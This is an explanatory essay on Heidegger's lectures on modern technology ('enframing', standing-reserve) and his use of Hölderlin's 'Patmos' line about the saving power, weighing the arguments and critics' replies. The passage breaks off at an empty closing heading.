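# Heidegger on the danger of technology and Hölderlin's "saving power"

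## What did Heidegger mean by technology, and where does the Hölderlin line come from?

"The saving power" is the usual English translation of a phrase by the German poet Friedrich Hölderlin (1770–1843). The philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) used it in lectures on modern technology that he gave between 1949 and 1953. He held that the supreme danger of technology is a way of seeing in which everything appears as a supply available on demand and every other way of seeing disappears. He also held that this danger contains the possibility of rescue, and he quoted two lines from Hölderlin's poem "Patmos" to express this: "But where danger is, grows / The saving power also."

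Heidegger came from Meßkirch, a small Catholic town in Baden, and became famous with *Being and Time* (1927). His lifelong subject was what he called Being. He meant what it is for anything to be, as people of a given age understand it, and not a thing or a god. He became rector of the University of Freiburg in April 1933, joined the Nazi party the next month, resigned as rector a year later and stayed in the party until 1945.

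His reading of Hölderlin belongs partly to that history. Wenz (2019), in *Der Ister. Heidegger deutet Hölderlin*, lists the lecture courses Heidegger gave on the poet under the regime, in 1934–35, 1941–42 and 1942. In the earliest, Heidegger called Hölderlin the poet of the Germans and described making him a power in the nation's history as "politics" in the highest sense. After the war, Heidegger maintained that his involvement had ended with the rectorate and had given way to distance, even opposition. The courses were published only in the 1980s, after his death. Wenz reports that many interpreters think they undermine his account, though most critics accept that his idea of a people was not fundamentally racial. Heidegger had thus long assigned Hölderlin a historical mission when he quoted "Patmos" on technology.

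Heidegger had used the same two lines in 1946, in "What Are Poets For?", a talk in memory of the poet Rainer Maria Rilke. The danger there is a "world's night" in which the gods have fled and people no longer notice that anything is missing. On 1 December 1949 he gave four lectures in Bremen under the joint title "Insight Into That Which Is": "The Thing", "Enframing", "The Danger" and "The Turning". He revised and greatly expanded "Enframing" into *The Question Concerning Technology*, which he delivered in Munich on 18 November 1953 and published in 1954. (One English edition wrongly dates the lecture to 1955, when the text was already in print.) He quotes "Patmos" in both "The Turning" and the Munich lecture, but the Munich lecture explains more fully what technology is.

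### Correct, but not yet true

Most people would say that technology is a means to an end, or that it is something human beings do. The two answers belong together, since setting ends and finding means to them is a human activity. Heidegger calls this definition "uncannily" correct, because it fits modern technology, such as a radar station or a hydroelectric plant, as well as older technology, such as a weather vane or a sawmill in a Black Forest valley.

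Heidegger objects that a correct statement can leave out what matters most. In his usage, a statement is correct when it identifies something relevant about a thing, but true only when it uncovers the thing's essence, roughly what the thing most basically is. Describing a wedding ring as four grams of gold, for example, would be correct but not true. He adds that the essence of technology need not be technological, just as what makes every tree a tree is not itself a tree.

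If technology is only a means, people just need to handle it properly, and the will to master it grows more urgent as it threatens to slip from human control. But if technology is more than a means, mastery may be the wrong goal. Heidegger thinks people are most captive to technology when they regard it as neutral, because they then stop asking what it is.

It seems fair, up to a point, to object that a definition only needs to be correct, and that Heidegger is using "true" in a special sense. His distinction between correct and true is useful only if he can say what the ordinary definition misses, and he tries to do so by asking what a means is.

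### The chalice

A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause. Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished four causes, which Heidegger illustrates with a silver chalice made for a religious rite. The first is the matter, silver. The second is the form, which makes the thing a chalice and not a brooch or a ring. The third is the *telos*, usually translated as "purpose", which Heidegger reads as what gives the thing its bounds. Here the rite defines the cup in advance as a sacrificial vessel. The fourth is the silversmith.

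Heidegger argues that the chalice owes its existence to all four causes together, whereas modern readers tend to treat the silversmith as the real cause and the other three as conditions he works with. He takes the Greek word for cause, *aition*, to mean that to which something else is indebted. The silversmith considers the other three causes and gathers them so that the chalice can appear. Heidegger even denies that Aristotle had any notion of an efficient cause, a maker who produces an effect. This looks overstated, since Aristotle's *Physics* counts the maker as a cause of what he makes. Heidegger's argument can rest on the weaker claim that making is only part of how a made thing comes about.

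The four causes all let something not yet present come into view. Heidegger calls this *poiesis*, or bringing-forth, a term he takes from Plato's *Symposium*. It includes craft, art, and growth. He ranks growth highest because a blossom opens by itself, while a chalice needs a craftsman.

Bringing-forth is in turn one form of revealing (*Entbergen*), the way things come to show themselves as something. Heidegger takes this to be the root sense of truth. The Greek word for truth is *aletheia*, which he understands as unconcealment. The Romans translated it as *veritas*, and people now usually take truth to mean the correctness of an idea. Heidegger connects technology to revealing through the Greek word *techne*, which covered the fine arts as well as handicraft and referred to a kind of knowing. Someone who builds a ship must first see the finished ship in the timber, and Heidegger locates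 *techne* in that seeing more than in the sawing and joining. His answer to the question about means is therefore that a thing must already have shown itself as usable before anybody can use it as a means.

### From the windmill to the airliner

Heidegger argues that modern technology is also a revealing, but of a different kind from Greek craft. He is answering an objection he raises himself, that his account may suit Greek craftsmen but hardly suits turbines, which depend on modern physics. The modern kind of revealing, which he calls "challenging," demands that nature supply energy that people can extract and store.

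Heidegger contrasts an old windmill with a coal district. The windmill's sails turn when the wind blows, but the miller does not unlock energy from the air in order to store it. In the coal district, the land appears as a deposit. Its coal is stockpiled, ready to deliver the sun's warmth stored in it, which will make steam to drive a factory's wheels. Farming can be of either kind. A peasant who sows grain entrusts it to the forces of growth and watches over it, whereas the mechanized food industry drives the soil toward maximum yield at minimum expense. By the same test, a modern wind turbine feeding a grid would belong with the coal, because the contrast is not about pollution or the age of the machines as such.

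The best-known example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined the river's banks for centuries and left the river as it was. Heidegger reverses the usual description of the power plant by saying that the river is dammed up into the plant, which makes the river a supplier of water pressure. He contrasts this Rhine with "The Rhine", the title of a hymn by Hölderlin. He anticipates the objection that the river is still there in the landscape, and answers that perhaps it is, but as an item on call for tour groups sent by the vacation industry. This answer is a little too quick, since it ignores the people who live beside the river or swim in it, but it shows how broadly he means the claim to apply, because even a view that nobody burns or stores can become stock.

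Heidegger says that things in this way become standing-reserve (*Bestand*), which means they count only as stock, on call for further use. According to him, an airliner on a runway is a guaranteed possibility of transport, with every part ready for takeoff. One can also picture it as an object, a large machine standing over there, but he thinks that picture hides what it is. An object stands over against a person, who can walk round it and wonder at it, whereas standing-reserve lacks this independence because it has a place only within a chain of orders.

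People give the orders, but they did not choose to see things this way. Heidegger's example is a forester who measures felled timber on the same path his grandfather walked. The lumber industry now directs his work, whether he knows it or not. The industry responds to demand for cellulose, which comes from demand for paper for newspapers and magazines, and no one involved decided that a forest should show itself as cellulose.

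Heidegger uses the word *Gestell* for the way of revealing that challenges people to order everything as standing-reserve. In ordinary German it means a frame or rack, such as a bookrack, and he admits that his use of it is strange. He builds it from *stellen*, "to set" or "to place", and the prefix *Ge-*, which indicates a gathering, as in *Gebirg*, a mountain range. The standard English translation is "enframing", and a newer one is "positionality". Enframing is not a machine, the sum of all machines, or a general class that includes turbines and radio transmitters. Heidegger says that it does not happen somewhere beyond all human doing, though the word can sound like the name of a hidden agent that commands people. He also says that it does not happen decisively through human beings.

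Heidegger also thinks enframing is older than the machines. Mathematical physics began in the seventeenth century and power machinery in the later eighteenth, which suggests that science came first and technology applied it. He accepts these dates but rejects the conclusion. Physicists were already treating nature as a system of forces that they could calculate in advance, so enframing was at work in physics before anyone built an engine. This is an interesting claim about early science, but if enframing can operate for two centuries before showing itself, the order of events can hardly count against the theory.

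The last term is destining (*Geschick*), the sending of people in a given age into a way of revealing that they did not choose or make. *Geschick* is related to *schicken*, "to send", and Heidegger also connects it with *Geschichte*, "history". He says that things have shown themselves in the light of Ideas since Plato, but that Plato was responding to something that addressed him and did not bring this about himself. Bringing-forth was also a destining, so the term is not inherently negative. Heidegger says a destining does not compel people as fate would, but many critics have doubted him. He considers enframing the supreme danger because it drives out every other way of revealing and conceals that it is itself a way of revealing.

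### "Patmos"

At this point in the Munich lecture Heidegger quotes Hölderlin. The poem, which isn't about machines, originated in a German prince's unhappiness with Bible scholars. In January 1802 Friedrich V, Landgrave of the tiny state of Hesse-Homburg, complained to the elderly poet Friedrich Gottlieb Klopstock that enlightened interpreters were watering down Scripture, and asked him for an ode to put them to shame. Klopstock declined in April, saying that he had said enough about religion and that the scholars would only write against him.

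Hölderlin seems to have taken over the commission that autumn, when he visited his friend Isaac von Sinclair, the Landgrave's envoy, in Regensburg. Deibl (2025), in *Between Analysis and Metaphor*, finds no direct evidence that Hölderlin and the Landgrave met there but thinks some contact highly likely. Hölderlin sent a fair copy on 13 January 1803, and Sinclair presented it on 30 January, the Landgrave's fifty-fifth birthday.

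The poem has fifteen stanzas and is named after Patmos, the Aegean island where, by tradition, John wrote the Book of Revelation. It opens, in Deibl's English, "Near is / and difficult to grasp, the God." The lines on danger and rescue come next, followed by a mountain landscape where eagles live in darkness, the "sons of the Alps" cross an abyss on lightly built bridges, and people who love one another languish on separate peaks. The speaker asks for water and wings to cross over and return. A spirit carries him off to the Greek East and to Patmos, and from there the poem turns to the Last Supper, the death of Christ and the scattering of the disciples.

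In the poem, the danger is separation from a god who is close but out of reach, and also from other people and the past. Luigi Reitani, a Hölderlin editor, describes this god as an "absent presence". Reitani (2015), in *Patmos. Bericht über die Arbeitsgruppe in Konstanz am 13. Juni 2014*, points out that God can be called near and hard to grasp only in relation to someone who feels him near and fails to grasp him, so the opening concerns God as human beings perceive him. Hölderlin was not content with the opening, and in a later revision he wrote that no one grasps God alone. Reitani notes that this leaves open whether people might do so together.

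The meaning of rescue in the poem is less clear. Hölderlin ends by asking that people tend the "solid letter" of Scripture and interpret it well, with German song to follow. On Deibl's reading, he was trying to connect the old way of living inside the biblical story with the new critical analysis, which was much less than the Landgrave had asked for. Rescue would then mean carrying something over from the old way to the new, with no guarantee of success.

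Deibl finds the same uncertainty in the line break. If Hölderlin had ended the line after "danger is", the couplet would verge on cynicism, because rescue plainly does not always grow where there is danger. He ended it on the verb "wächst" ("grows") instead: "Wo aber Gefahr ist, wächst / Das Rettende auch." As the philologist Roland Reuß observed, the danger itself seems to grow for a moment, until the reader reaches the verb's subject in the next line. Read this way, the lines express trust rather than state a law.

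In the Munich lecture, Heidegger leaves out the two lines about the god and makes his inference conditional on there being "truth in Hölderlin's words". He is more open about his approach in *The Turn*, a newer translation of "The Turning", where he proposes to think the saying "even more essentially than the poet poetized it". A god whom people cannot grasp does resemble a truth that withdraws from them. But the poem cannot serve as evidence about technology, so the argument must rest on what Heidegger says about enframing.

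### Is it a "power"?

*Das Rettende* is a noun made from the participle of *retten*, "to save" or "to rescue". It means "that which saves", which is how Deibl translates it, and contains no word for "power". The newer version of the Bremen lecture has "what saves". James Mitchell (2022), in *Poems of Friedrich Hölderlin*, has "A rescuing agency grows as well", which adds an agent and moves the verb across the line break, into the smoother order that Deibl warns against. The version with "the saving power" keeps the verb where Hölderlin put it, but it encourages readers to look for a force that will arrive and defeat technology. The German leaves open whether what saves is a force, a person, an event or something else.

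To save usually means to snatch a threatened thing from ruin so that it can go on as before. In the Munich lecture, Heidegger gives the verb another sense, to bring something home into its essence so that the essence properly appears for the first time. In the Bremen lecture, he adds freeing, sparing, sheltering and guarding, and recalls that the eighteenth-century writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing used *Rettung* for the vindication of people whom history had wrongly condemned. Lessing's vindications restored to these people what was rightfully theirs and kept it safe, but did not remove them from danger.

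## Why is enframing the supreme danger, and how could it also save?

Heidegger needs to show that enframing is more dangerous than any earlier way of revealing, and that it could also give people back what it threatens to take from them. In the Munich lecture, he argues for the first claim roughly as follows.

1. Every destining is a danger, because people can misread what they see, however it shows itself. Heidegger's example is God. People who see the world as a web of causes and effects can come to think of God as one more cause, the maker of everything else, and God then loses "the mysteriousness of his distance". He thinks this happens even in theology.

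2. Under enframing, people come close to being standing-reserve themselves. Someone who meets nothing but stock, and whose only part is to order it, reaches the point "where he himself will have to be taken as standing-reserve". Heidegger hears this in talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. The chain of orders that runs from the forester's timber to the newspaper ends in people too, because the press turns out a ready-made public opinion that is available on demand.

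3. The same people imagine that they are lords of the earth. Everything they meet seems to be their own construct, until it looks as though they meet only themselves everywhere. Heidegger credits the physicist Werner Heisenberg with seeing that the world must now look this way. He adds that people in fact meet themselves nowhere, since they overlook that they can order things only because things have already shown themselves as available.

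4. Enframing "drives out every other possibility of revealing", above all bringing-forth.

5. It also hides that it is a revealing. The ordering of stock goes on without letting "this revealing as such" appear.

One person can easily be both stock and lord. A manager who ranks her staff by output may feel in command while her own superiors rank her by the same figures.

Earlier ages presumably favoured one way of seeing things too, so the argument that enframing is the supreme danger depends mostly on the claim that enframing hides its own character as a revealing. Suppose two foresters measure the same stand of spruce, and both record the volume, the grade and the likely price. The older man knows that he is looking at the wood as timber, and that he would look at it differently if he had come to pick mushrooms or to be alone. The younger man knows the forest only through the inventory.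 When a villager tells him that her family has walked there every Easter for generations, he does not contradict her, but enters it under recreational value, next to the cubic metres. He has lost the other ways of seeing the forest, and because his measurements are already correct, better ones would not help him realise that the inventory is itself a way of seeing it.

In *The Turning*, Heidegger compares this to forgetting. Enframing disguises even its own disguising, just as a person who has completely forgotten something has also forgotten that there was anything to remember. The philosopher Iain Thomson calls this a "double forgetting". His *The Danger and the Promise of Heidegger* (2004) argues that people could become so satisfied with improving themselves and their surroundings that nothing would seem to be missing, and the worst outcome would look like the best one. This claim is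 hard to test, because a person's sincere report that nothing is missing would count in its favour.

### From the danger to the rescue

If people are in danger of losing sight of revealing and of their own part in it, then saving them, in Heidegger's sense of bringing something home into its essence, would mean recovering that part, and the machines could keep running. The lecture continues:

6. If there is "truth in Hölderlin's words", enframing cannot consist only in blocking truth. It "must harbor in itself the growth of the saving power".

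7. The essence of a thing is the way it goes on being what it is. The German noun *Wesen* ("essence") comes from an old verb, and Heidegger finds a trace of that verb in a poem by Johann Peter Hebel, where *Weserei* means the town hall, the place where the life of the village goes on. The essence of a state, similarly, is how it governs itself, develops and decays. He takes the old verb to mean the same as *währen*, "to last".

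8. "Only what is granted endures." For Plato, what truly lasts is permanent: particular houses come and go, but the Idea "house" remains. Heidegger doubts that lasting has to mean permanence. He notices that Goethe once wrote *fortgewähren*, "to grant permanently", in place of *fortwähren*, "to endure permanently", and he concludes that lasting and granting (*gewähren*) belong together.

9. Enframing lasts as the essence of technology, so it too must be something granted. Heidegger admits that this looks like "a horrendous blunder", because challenging seems to be the opposite of granting. But enframing does start people on a way of revealing, and so lets them into something that they could neither invent nor make.

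10. Revealing needs people. They have a share in it, and their highest dignity is to keep watch over the way things come out of hiding, and over the hiding too.

11. The extreme danger may therefore bring to light how closely people belong to revealing, "provided that we, for our part, begin to pay heed". Technology harbours "the possible arising of the saving power".

For the younger forester, rescue would begin when he noticed that the inventory was a way of seeing, and that he had grown into it without choosing it. He could learn this from the inventory itself, without needing an untouched forest, which is why Heidegger looks for the saving power inside enframing.

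### When the danger appears as danger

The Bremen lecture of 1949 reaches a bolder conclusion by a shorter route, without Hebel and Goethe. Heidegger writes: "The selfsame danger is, when it is as the danger, the saving power." His argument concerns forgetting. As long as enframing disguises itself, technology looks like a means under human control and nobody recognizes the danger as such. Once the danger comes to light, so does the forgetting, and Heidegger says that a forgetting that has come to light "is no longer oblivion".

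This seems right as far as it goes. Most dangers do not shrink when people notice them, but if a danger consists partly in people's failure to notice it, noticing removes that part. It removes only that part, however. The ways of revealing that enframing has driven out do not return just because somebody sees that they are gone, much as realising that you have forgotten a name does not bring it back. Heidegger acknowledges this in the Munich lecture, where he says of looking into the danger, "Through this we are not yet saved."

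Heidegger's 1949 claim that the danger is the saving power is conditional, like the "possible arising" of 1953, though it sounds much less cautious. The danger is the saving power only "when it is as the danger", and Heidegger says that nobody knows when or how this will happen. He calls the turn a favour "as yet ungranted". The two lectures differ more in how they picture the change. In Bremen in 1949, it comes suddenly, like a flash of lightning, and nothing brings it about. In Munich in 1953, the saving power takes root and thrives quietly, in its own time. Technology does not disappear in either lecture. This fits Heidegger's comparison in Bremen between the change and getting over grief, since the painful thing remains there too.

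Heidegger does not seem to have regarded the later wording as a correction. In 1962 he published the Bremen text unaltered, in one volume with the Munich lecture. In an interview that Schürmann quotes in *Heidegger On Being And Acting* (1987), he said that the relation between Being and human beings concealed in technology "might some day come to light", but that he did not know whether it would. He therefore asserts that seeing the danger would save, without predicting that people will see it.

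### Evidence or illustration?

Heidegger offers no independent reason to think Hölderlin's lines true, and he would probably reject the demand for one. Melberg, in *Hölderlin Heideggera*, cites a preface in which Heidegger says that his readings of Hölderlin spring from a necessity of thinking and disclaims any contribution to literary history or aesthetics. Bambach (2024), in *Heidegger on Poetic Thinking*, takes Heidegger's turn to poetry to be a different way of doing philosophy. On this view the couplet is a hint about where to look, rather than proof or decoration, and in Bremen Heidegger calls it a "beckoning sign".

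Heidegger uses Hölderlin's lines as a premise in the Munich lecture, but a hint cannot prove anything, even if it needs no proof itself. The lines are his only support for saying that enframing "must" harbour the saving power. He relies on them again at the weakest point of the argument, where he asks whether so dangerous a destining can still be called a granting and answers yes, "if in this destining the saving power is said to grow". His only basis so far for saying that it grows is Hölderlin's couplet. The argument is circular, because he uses this growth to show that there is a granting, but needs the granting to explain how a saving power could grow in enframing.

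Heidegger can avoid the circle because he has also given a reason that does not depend on the poem, which is that people found themselves already in enframing rather than making it. If the argument starts there, "must" has to become "may". That change would have little effect on his conclusion, since he concludes only that there is a "possible arising".

### Does a gift have to save?

The step from lasting to granting is weaker still. It rests on a similarity between *währen* and *gewähren*, backed by one unusual word in Goethe. That is not much better than inferring that only final things endure because the English verb "to last" sounds the same as the adjective in "the last train". Nor is it obvious that only what is granted endures, since a boulder lasts a long time without anyone having granted it.

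Heidegger could answer that he is talking about ways of revealing, not boulders, and that he offers the thought only tentatively. On that reading, the sentence means that no way of revealing lasts unless people have first been let into it. This is more plausible, but it adds almost nothing to what he already meant by a destining. The wordplay does suggest a gift, and with it goodwill, which he has not argued for.

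A real gift may not rescue the person who receives it. A person does not make her own fever, and it may teach her something about her body, but neither fact makes it a cure. Heidegger says that the granting which sends people into any revealing "is as such the saving power". If so, every destining both endangers and saves, and it is unclear why the supreme danger should have any special connection with rescue.

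Heidegger has a better argument that does not depend on German verbs. In the passage on the forester, he says that people never become mere standing-reserve, because they take part in the ordering. Things can count as stock only for someone, so even enframing depends on the human capacity that it obscures. This gives "needed" a definite sense. But enframing could apparently work very well with people who order things and never think about what they are doing. Rescue would require them to keep watch, and the argument does not show how their role in ordering would lead them to do so.

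Thomson tries to close this gap by treating danger and rescue as two aspects of one thing. He compares them to the drawing that viewers can see as a duck or a rabbit, but not as both at once. Someone who sees only the duck does not notice that anything is missing, because the duck takes the rabbit's place. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since neither animal hides the other by nature, whereas the danger does hide the promise. In *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), Thomson connects this view to a 1969 seminar in which Heidegger likened enframing to a "photographic negative" of *Ereignis*, the event in which people and things come into their own.

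On this reading, enframing treats things as forces and resources with no meaning of their own, so Being itself looks like nothing. But seeing Being as nothing is still a way of understanding Being. The switch from danger to saving power comes when a person takes this "nothing" as a sign that there is more in things than any account has captured. Thomson illustrates what can follow with Michelangelo, who brings David out of a block of marble and at the same time comes into his own as a sculptor.

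This explains better than the Goethe passage how the danger itself could save, but it assumes that things really do hold more than enframing shows. A duck-rabbit contains a rabbit because somebody drew it that way, and a negative yields a print only because light once fell on the film. Likewise, if things hold nothing more than enframing shows, the switch reveals nothing and is only a change of mood.

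Heidegger may have been dissatisfied himself. According to a story Thomson repeats, Heidegger's pupil Hans-Georg Gadamer told the philosopher Gianni Vattimo that Heidegger considered his failure to work out this connection a greater failure of his thought than his involvement with Nazism. The story is third-hand, and the comparison is rather appalling if he made it, but it fits the texts, which leave the connection undeveloped.

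### Ziarek's reply

Ziarek (2021), in *The (Techno-)Poetical Rescue*, accepts that Heidegger's appeal to Hölderlin can look "unmotivated", especially in English, but thinks the German explains it. Heidegger's word for revealing, *Entbergen*, contains the verb *bergen*, which means both to hide or shelter and to rescue or salvage, so the word already carries the idea of rescue without the poem. The prefix *ent-* can mark either the removal of a shelter or the beginning of one. Revealing in the full sense therefore brings a thing into the open while protecting something of it. Enframing pushes towards complete exposure, in which everything is available for calculation, but because it is still an *Entbergen*, it still involves sheltering.

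Ziarek describes rescue as freeing the sheltering that enframing covers over, rather than escaping technology. He links this rescue to mortality. People would recover the sense that each moment comes only once and already contains its own ending, which no inventory can record.

The reply successfully answers the charge that Heidegger introduced the saving power without any basis. It also has some biographical support, since Thomson notes that the translator David Farrell Krell remembered Heidegger personally stressing the sense of *bergen* as sheltering and preserving. The reply is less successful as a defence of the inference, because it replaces one piece of wordplay with another. The idea of rescue comes from the German, since the Greek *aletheia* contains *lethe*, which means concealment or forgetting and does not suggest rescue.

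Heidegger's claim that no way of showing a thing exhausts it still holds when put in other terms. The spruce wood in the inventory is still a place where someone could walk at Easter, whether or not the forester records that. This is a good reason, and probably Heidegger's best, to think that something remains outside enframing. But it is not yet a reason to think that anyone will find it again, and Ziarek himself accepts that enframing can "mute the very possibility of rescue".

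### How total is enframing?

Heidegger claims that enframing drives out every other way of revealing and hides the fact that it has done so. If that were entirely true, nobody could say it. But he does say it, and he describes the windmill, the chalice and the old bridge without treating them as stock. So either enframing is not total or he has somehow got outside it.

Heidegger's wording mostly supports the first option. He says that enframing "threatens" revealing and that people might lose access to a more original truth. In *The Turning*, he says that their hearing and seeing "are perishing through radio and film", not that they have perished. Thomson also reads the supreme danger as something that has not happened yet. On his reading, no earlier understanding of Being ever became permanent, but this one could. A threat of total loss is enough to make a danger supreme. But some of Heidegger's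 statements are much stronger, such as his answer about the Rhine and the tour groups.

At one point Heidegger seems to claim a position outside enframing. He dismisses accounts of the age in terms of decline, loss or catastrophe as "merely technological behavior", because they list symptoms and calculate from them. His own lecture sounds much like such an account. He replies that he is not describing the situation of the time, and that Being is expressing itself. Any other critic could claim the same exemption, and Heidegger gives his listeners no way to check who deserves it.

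The more modest reading also has a problem. If enframing is incomplete, other ways of revealing have survived beside it, in old poems, crafts and customs such as walking at Easter, and rescue might come from them. But Heidegger insists that what saves "does not stand next to the danger". He could reply that people notice what these survivals are worth only once enframing threatens them, much as a language gains devoted students when few speakers are left. The danger would then prompt the rescue but not be its source, which is a weaker claim than the one he made in Bremen.

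## Is the view fatalistic, or is there something people can do?

Even if enframing leaves room for rescue, Heidegger often sounds as though people can do nothing to help bring it about. In the Munich lecture, he says that human activity "can never directly counter this danger". In *The Turning*, he says that people will never master technology, since that would make them masters of Being, and that nobody can predict the turn. In a 1955 speech, he says that no individual, commission of statesmen and scientists, or conference of business leaders can brake or direct the course of the atomic age.

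But he rejects fatalism in the same lectures. A destining is "never a fate that compels". Enframing is "no blind destiny", and it cannot change unless people cooperate. When he asks in Bremen whether people are helplessly delivered over to technology, he answers that the direct opposite is true.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "fatalism", which can refer to at least three claims:

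- The outcome is already fixed.
- People cannot bring about the rescue by acting.
- Nothing people do matters to the outcome.

A farmer who depends on rain must accept that he cannot produce a harvest by his own efforts alone. But he need not think the harvest is already fixed, and he knows he will have none if he does not sow. Heidegger makes a similar comparison in the 1955 speech, saying that reflection must wait, as a farmer does, to see whether the seed will come up.

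### Fate, freedom and grief

Heidegger denies that the outcome is fixed. In Munich he distinguishes his view from the common talk of technology as the fate of the age, where "fate" means a course that nothing can alter. In Bremen he argues that enframing is one of the ways Being has sent itself to people, and that such sendings change, so another may already be waiting unseen. He is much closer to fatalism about the machines themselves, saying in 1955 that technical progress will move faster and faster and that nobody can stop it.

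His defence of human freedom is harder to assess, because he changes what the word means. In the Munich lecture, freedom originally has nothing to do with the will. A person becomes free by belonging to a destining as a listener (*Hörender*), and not as a bondsman (*Höriger*) who is "simply constrained to obey". But a reader who worries about fatalism usually wants to know whether people can choose. Someone who hears clearly that she lives under enframing still cannot choose to live under something else. She no longer has to push on blindly with technology or curse it as the work of the devil, but this is not the freedom that Heidegger's critics accuse him of denying.

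Heidegger thinks people can contribute to the rescue but cannot bring it about by themselves. He says that human activity cannot *directly* counter the danger, that human achievement *alone* cannot banish it, and that technology will not yield to "a human doing founded merely on itself". These qualifications leave room for a human contribution, and in the Bremen lectures he insists that one is needed. People will not overcome enframing (*überwinden*), but with their cooperation it can be surmounted (*verwinden*), as somebody gets over grief or pain. A widow cannot decide to finish grieving by the end of the month, but she does have to work through her grief by sorting through the clothes, answering the letters and letting herself remember.

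This comparison is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same lecture. Heidegger says there that nothing else brings Being about, that Being is never governed by cause and effect, and that the turn therefore happens "without mediation". If so, human cooperation cannot be even a partial cause of the turn. Perhaps he means that cooperation is necessary without being a cause, just as a person must have her eyes open to see lightning, though opening them does not cause the flash. Since he holds that Being needs people, an event that nobody saw would not count as a turn. On this reading, people can prevent the rescue by failing to prepare, but they cannot produce it.

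That is enough to make what people do matter, but it gives them very little guidance. Unlike a farmer, who learns from one harvest how to sow for the next, people who prepare for an unpredictable turn cannot find out whether their preparations are any good. Heidegger does not regard this as a defect. He thinks that knowing when the turn will come would be ruinous, because waiting belongs to the human essence.

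### "Only a god can still save us"

The sentence that did most to give Heidegger a reputation for fatalism is "Only a god can still save us." It comes from an interview he gave to the magazine *Der Spiegel* in September 1966, on condition that it appear only after his death. The magazine published it in May 1976, days after he died. The interviewers had asked whether an individual could still influence the web of forces that Heidegger described, or whether philosophy could do so by guiding people to a definite action. Just before this remark, he answered that neither philosophy nor any other merely human thought or effort could directly change the present state of the world.

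Heidegger said that people could use thinking and poetry to prepare for the god's appearance or for his absence. When the interviewers asked whether thinking could bring the god about, he said no, it could at most awaken a readiness to wait. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, in an essay published by Autonomies (2025), takes the remark about preparation to confirm that Heidegger's sentence about the god is not a "millennial prophecy".

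In *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, Thomson (2000) explains this god, which is not obviously a supernatural person, as a cultural event that would realign people's values all at once. He wonders whether such a god seemed for a time to arrive in the protests of May 1968. On that reading, the interview repeats Heidegger's 1949 view in more religious language. People cannot make the event happen, but they can be more or less ready for it.

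Heidegger's political remarks in the interview are harder to defend. He said he did not know which political system suited the technological age and was not convinced that it was democracy. He called democracy and the constitutional state half-measures because he thought they still assumed that people controlled technology. He also said that National Socialism had moved towards an adequate relationship with technology, but that its leaders were too limited in their thinking to reach one. His theory gives him no good reason to single out democracy. If no human institution can bring about the turn, a dictatorship cannot do it either, and dictators are hardly less likely than elected governments to think they control technology.

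### What Heidegger asks of people

In his Bremen lectures, Heidegger says that before people ask "What shall we do?" they should ask "How must we think?" He considers thinking a genuine activity, a way of lending Being a hand, so he is not telling people to think instead of acting. The order he proposes makes some sense. If a forester knows his wood only through its inventory and asks what he should do for it, he will probably try to improve the inventory. But Heidegger does not say how people could tell when they had thought enough to start asking what to do, so they might never get to that question.

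In a more practical sentence of the Munich lecture, Heidegger says that people may foster the saving power "here and now and in little things", which includes keeping the extreme danger in view. He gives no examples of these little things and turns almost at once to art.

Heidegger was speaking in a series on the arts in the technological age, organised by the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts. Art interests him because it is related to technology and yet fundamentally different from it. Both are ways of revealing, as the shared Greek name *techne* suggests, but art belongs to bringing-forth. He says that Greek art made the gods present, and that the Greeks neither enjoyed it aesthetically nor treated it as "a sector of cultural activity". Modern ministries fund museums as much the same kind of sector, so art as people now treat it may need rescuing too. He says "no one can tell" whether art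 can still do what it did in Greece. He also suggests that the frenzy of technology may entrench itself everywhere until technology's essence shows itself through everything technological. The two possibilities seem to call for very different conduct, since the first gives artists a task and the second appears to need only more technology.

Heidegger's most usable advice comes from his 1955 speech, the "Memorial Address". He distinguishes calculative thinking, which plans and investigates for definite purposes, from meditative thinking, which considers what things mean. He says people need both, and that anyone can think meditatively within their own limits. He warns that calculative thinking may one day be the only kind people accept.

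Heidegger recommends an attitude he calls *Gelassenheit*, or releasement. A person with this attitude says "yes" to using technical devices, because people cannot avoid using them, and "no" to letting them dominate and distort human life. She uses devices in a way that leaves her able to let go of them at any time. Heidegger pairs releasement with "openness to the mystery", which means attending to a meaning in technology that people did not invent and do not yet understand. He says that neither attitude comes about automatically and that both require persistent, courageous thinking.

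Medieval mystics such as Meister Eckhart used the word Gelassenheit ("releasement") for letting the world go and giving oneself to God, which raises an old puzzle about how anyone can try to stop willing. Heidegger takes up the puzzle in a dialogue based on a conversation he wrote down in 1944–45. One speaker says he wants "non-willing". Another points out that this could mean either deliberately renouncing the will or something that lies outside the will altogether. No act of will can reach the second, but renouncing the will may bring a person nearer to it. So people can practise this renunciation, but they can't guarantee where it leads.

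Thomson illustrates releasement with the Amish, who are more selective about technology than outsiders tend to assume. Some Amish communities live with a new device for years before deciding whether it will strengthen or weaken their solidarity. They have accepted high-tech electric barbecues and refused cars. Some let in mobile phones but keep them outside overnight, in the outhouse, so that calls cannot interrupt life in the home. Thomson also sees a limit to the idea that people should be able to let go of a device at any time. Someone with a pacemaker cannot do that, and it would be silly to call her a slave to technology.

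Releasement seems worthwhile even if the turn in the Western understanding of Being never comes. For example, a family that can put its phones away still has a better evening.

### Habermas on obedience

In *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), the German social philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) argued that the later Heidegger's talk of Being has no definite content that anyone could assess, but still encourages people to resign themselves to fate. Worse, in his view, it leaves them vaguely ready to obey an undefined authority.

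Heidegger partly replies to this with his contrast between the listener and the bondsman. Being does not issue orders, and a person who practises releasement will refuse some of the demands of her age. According to Thomson, Heidegger understood his critique of technology as his philosophical repudiation of Nazism. But if Being issues no orders, other people can easily claim to speak for it. In *The Turning*, Heidegger says that people answer the claim on them only when they renounce "human self-will", and he offers no test for telling a real claim from a false one. In November 1933 he had told the students of Freiburg that the Führer alone was the German reality and its law. Although he does not recommend obedience in his later work, he gives his readers little protection against it.

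David Kolb (1992) examines a related criticism by Habermas, that Heidegger insulates whole frameworks of meaning from correction. People may refute one claim after another within a framework without affecting the framework itself. Kolb answers that Habermas treats a "world" too much like a body of statements, while Heidegger is concerned with another level of meaning. Kolb still accepts a revised form of the objection, and concludes that Heidegger should probably give up the simple priority of each epoch's understanding of Being. This would help with the charge of fatalism, because local practices and decisions might then change that understanding from below.

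### Can people redesign technology?

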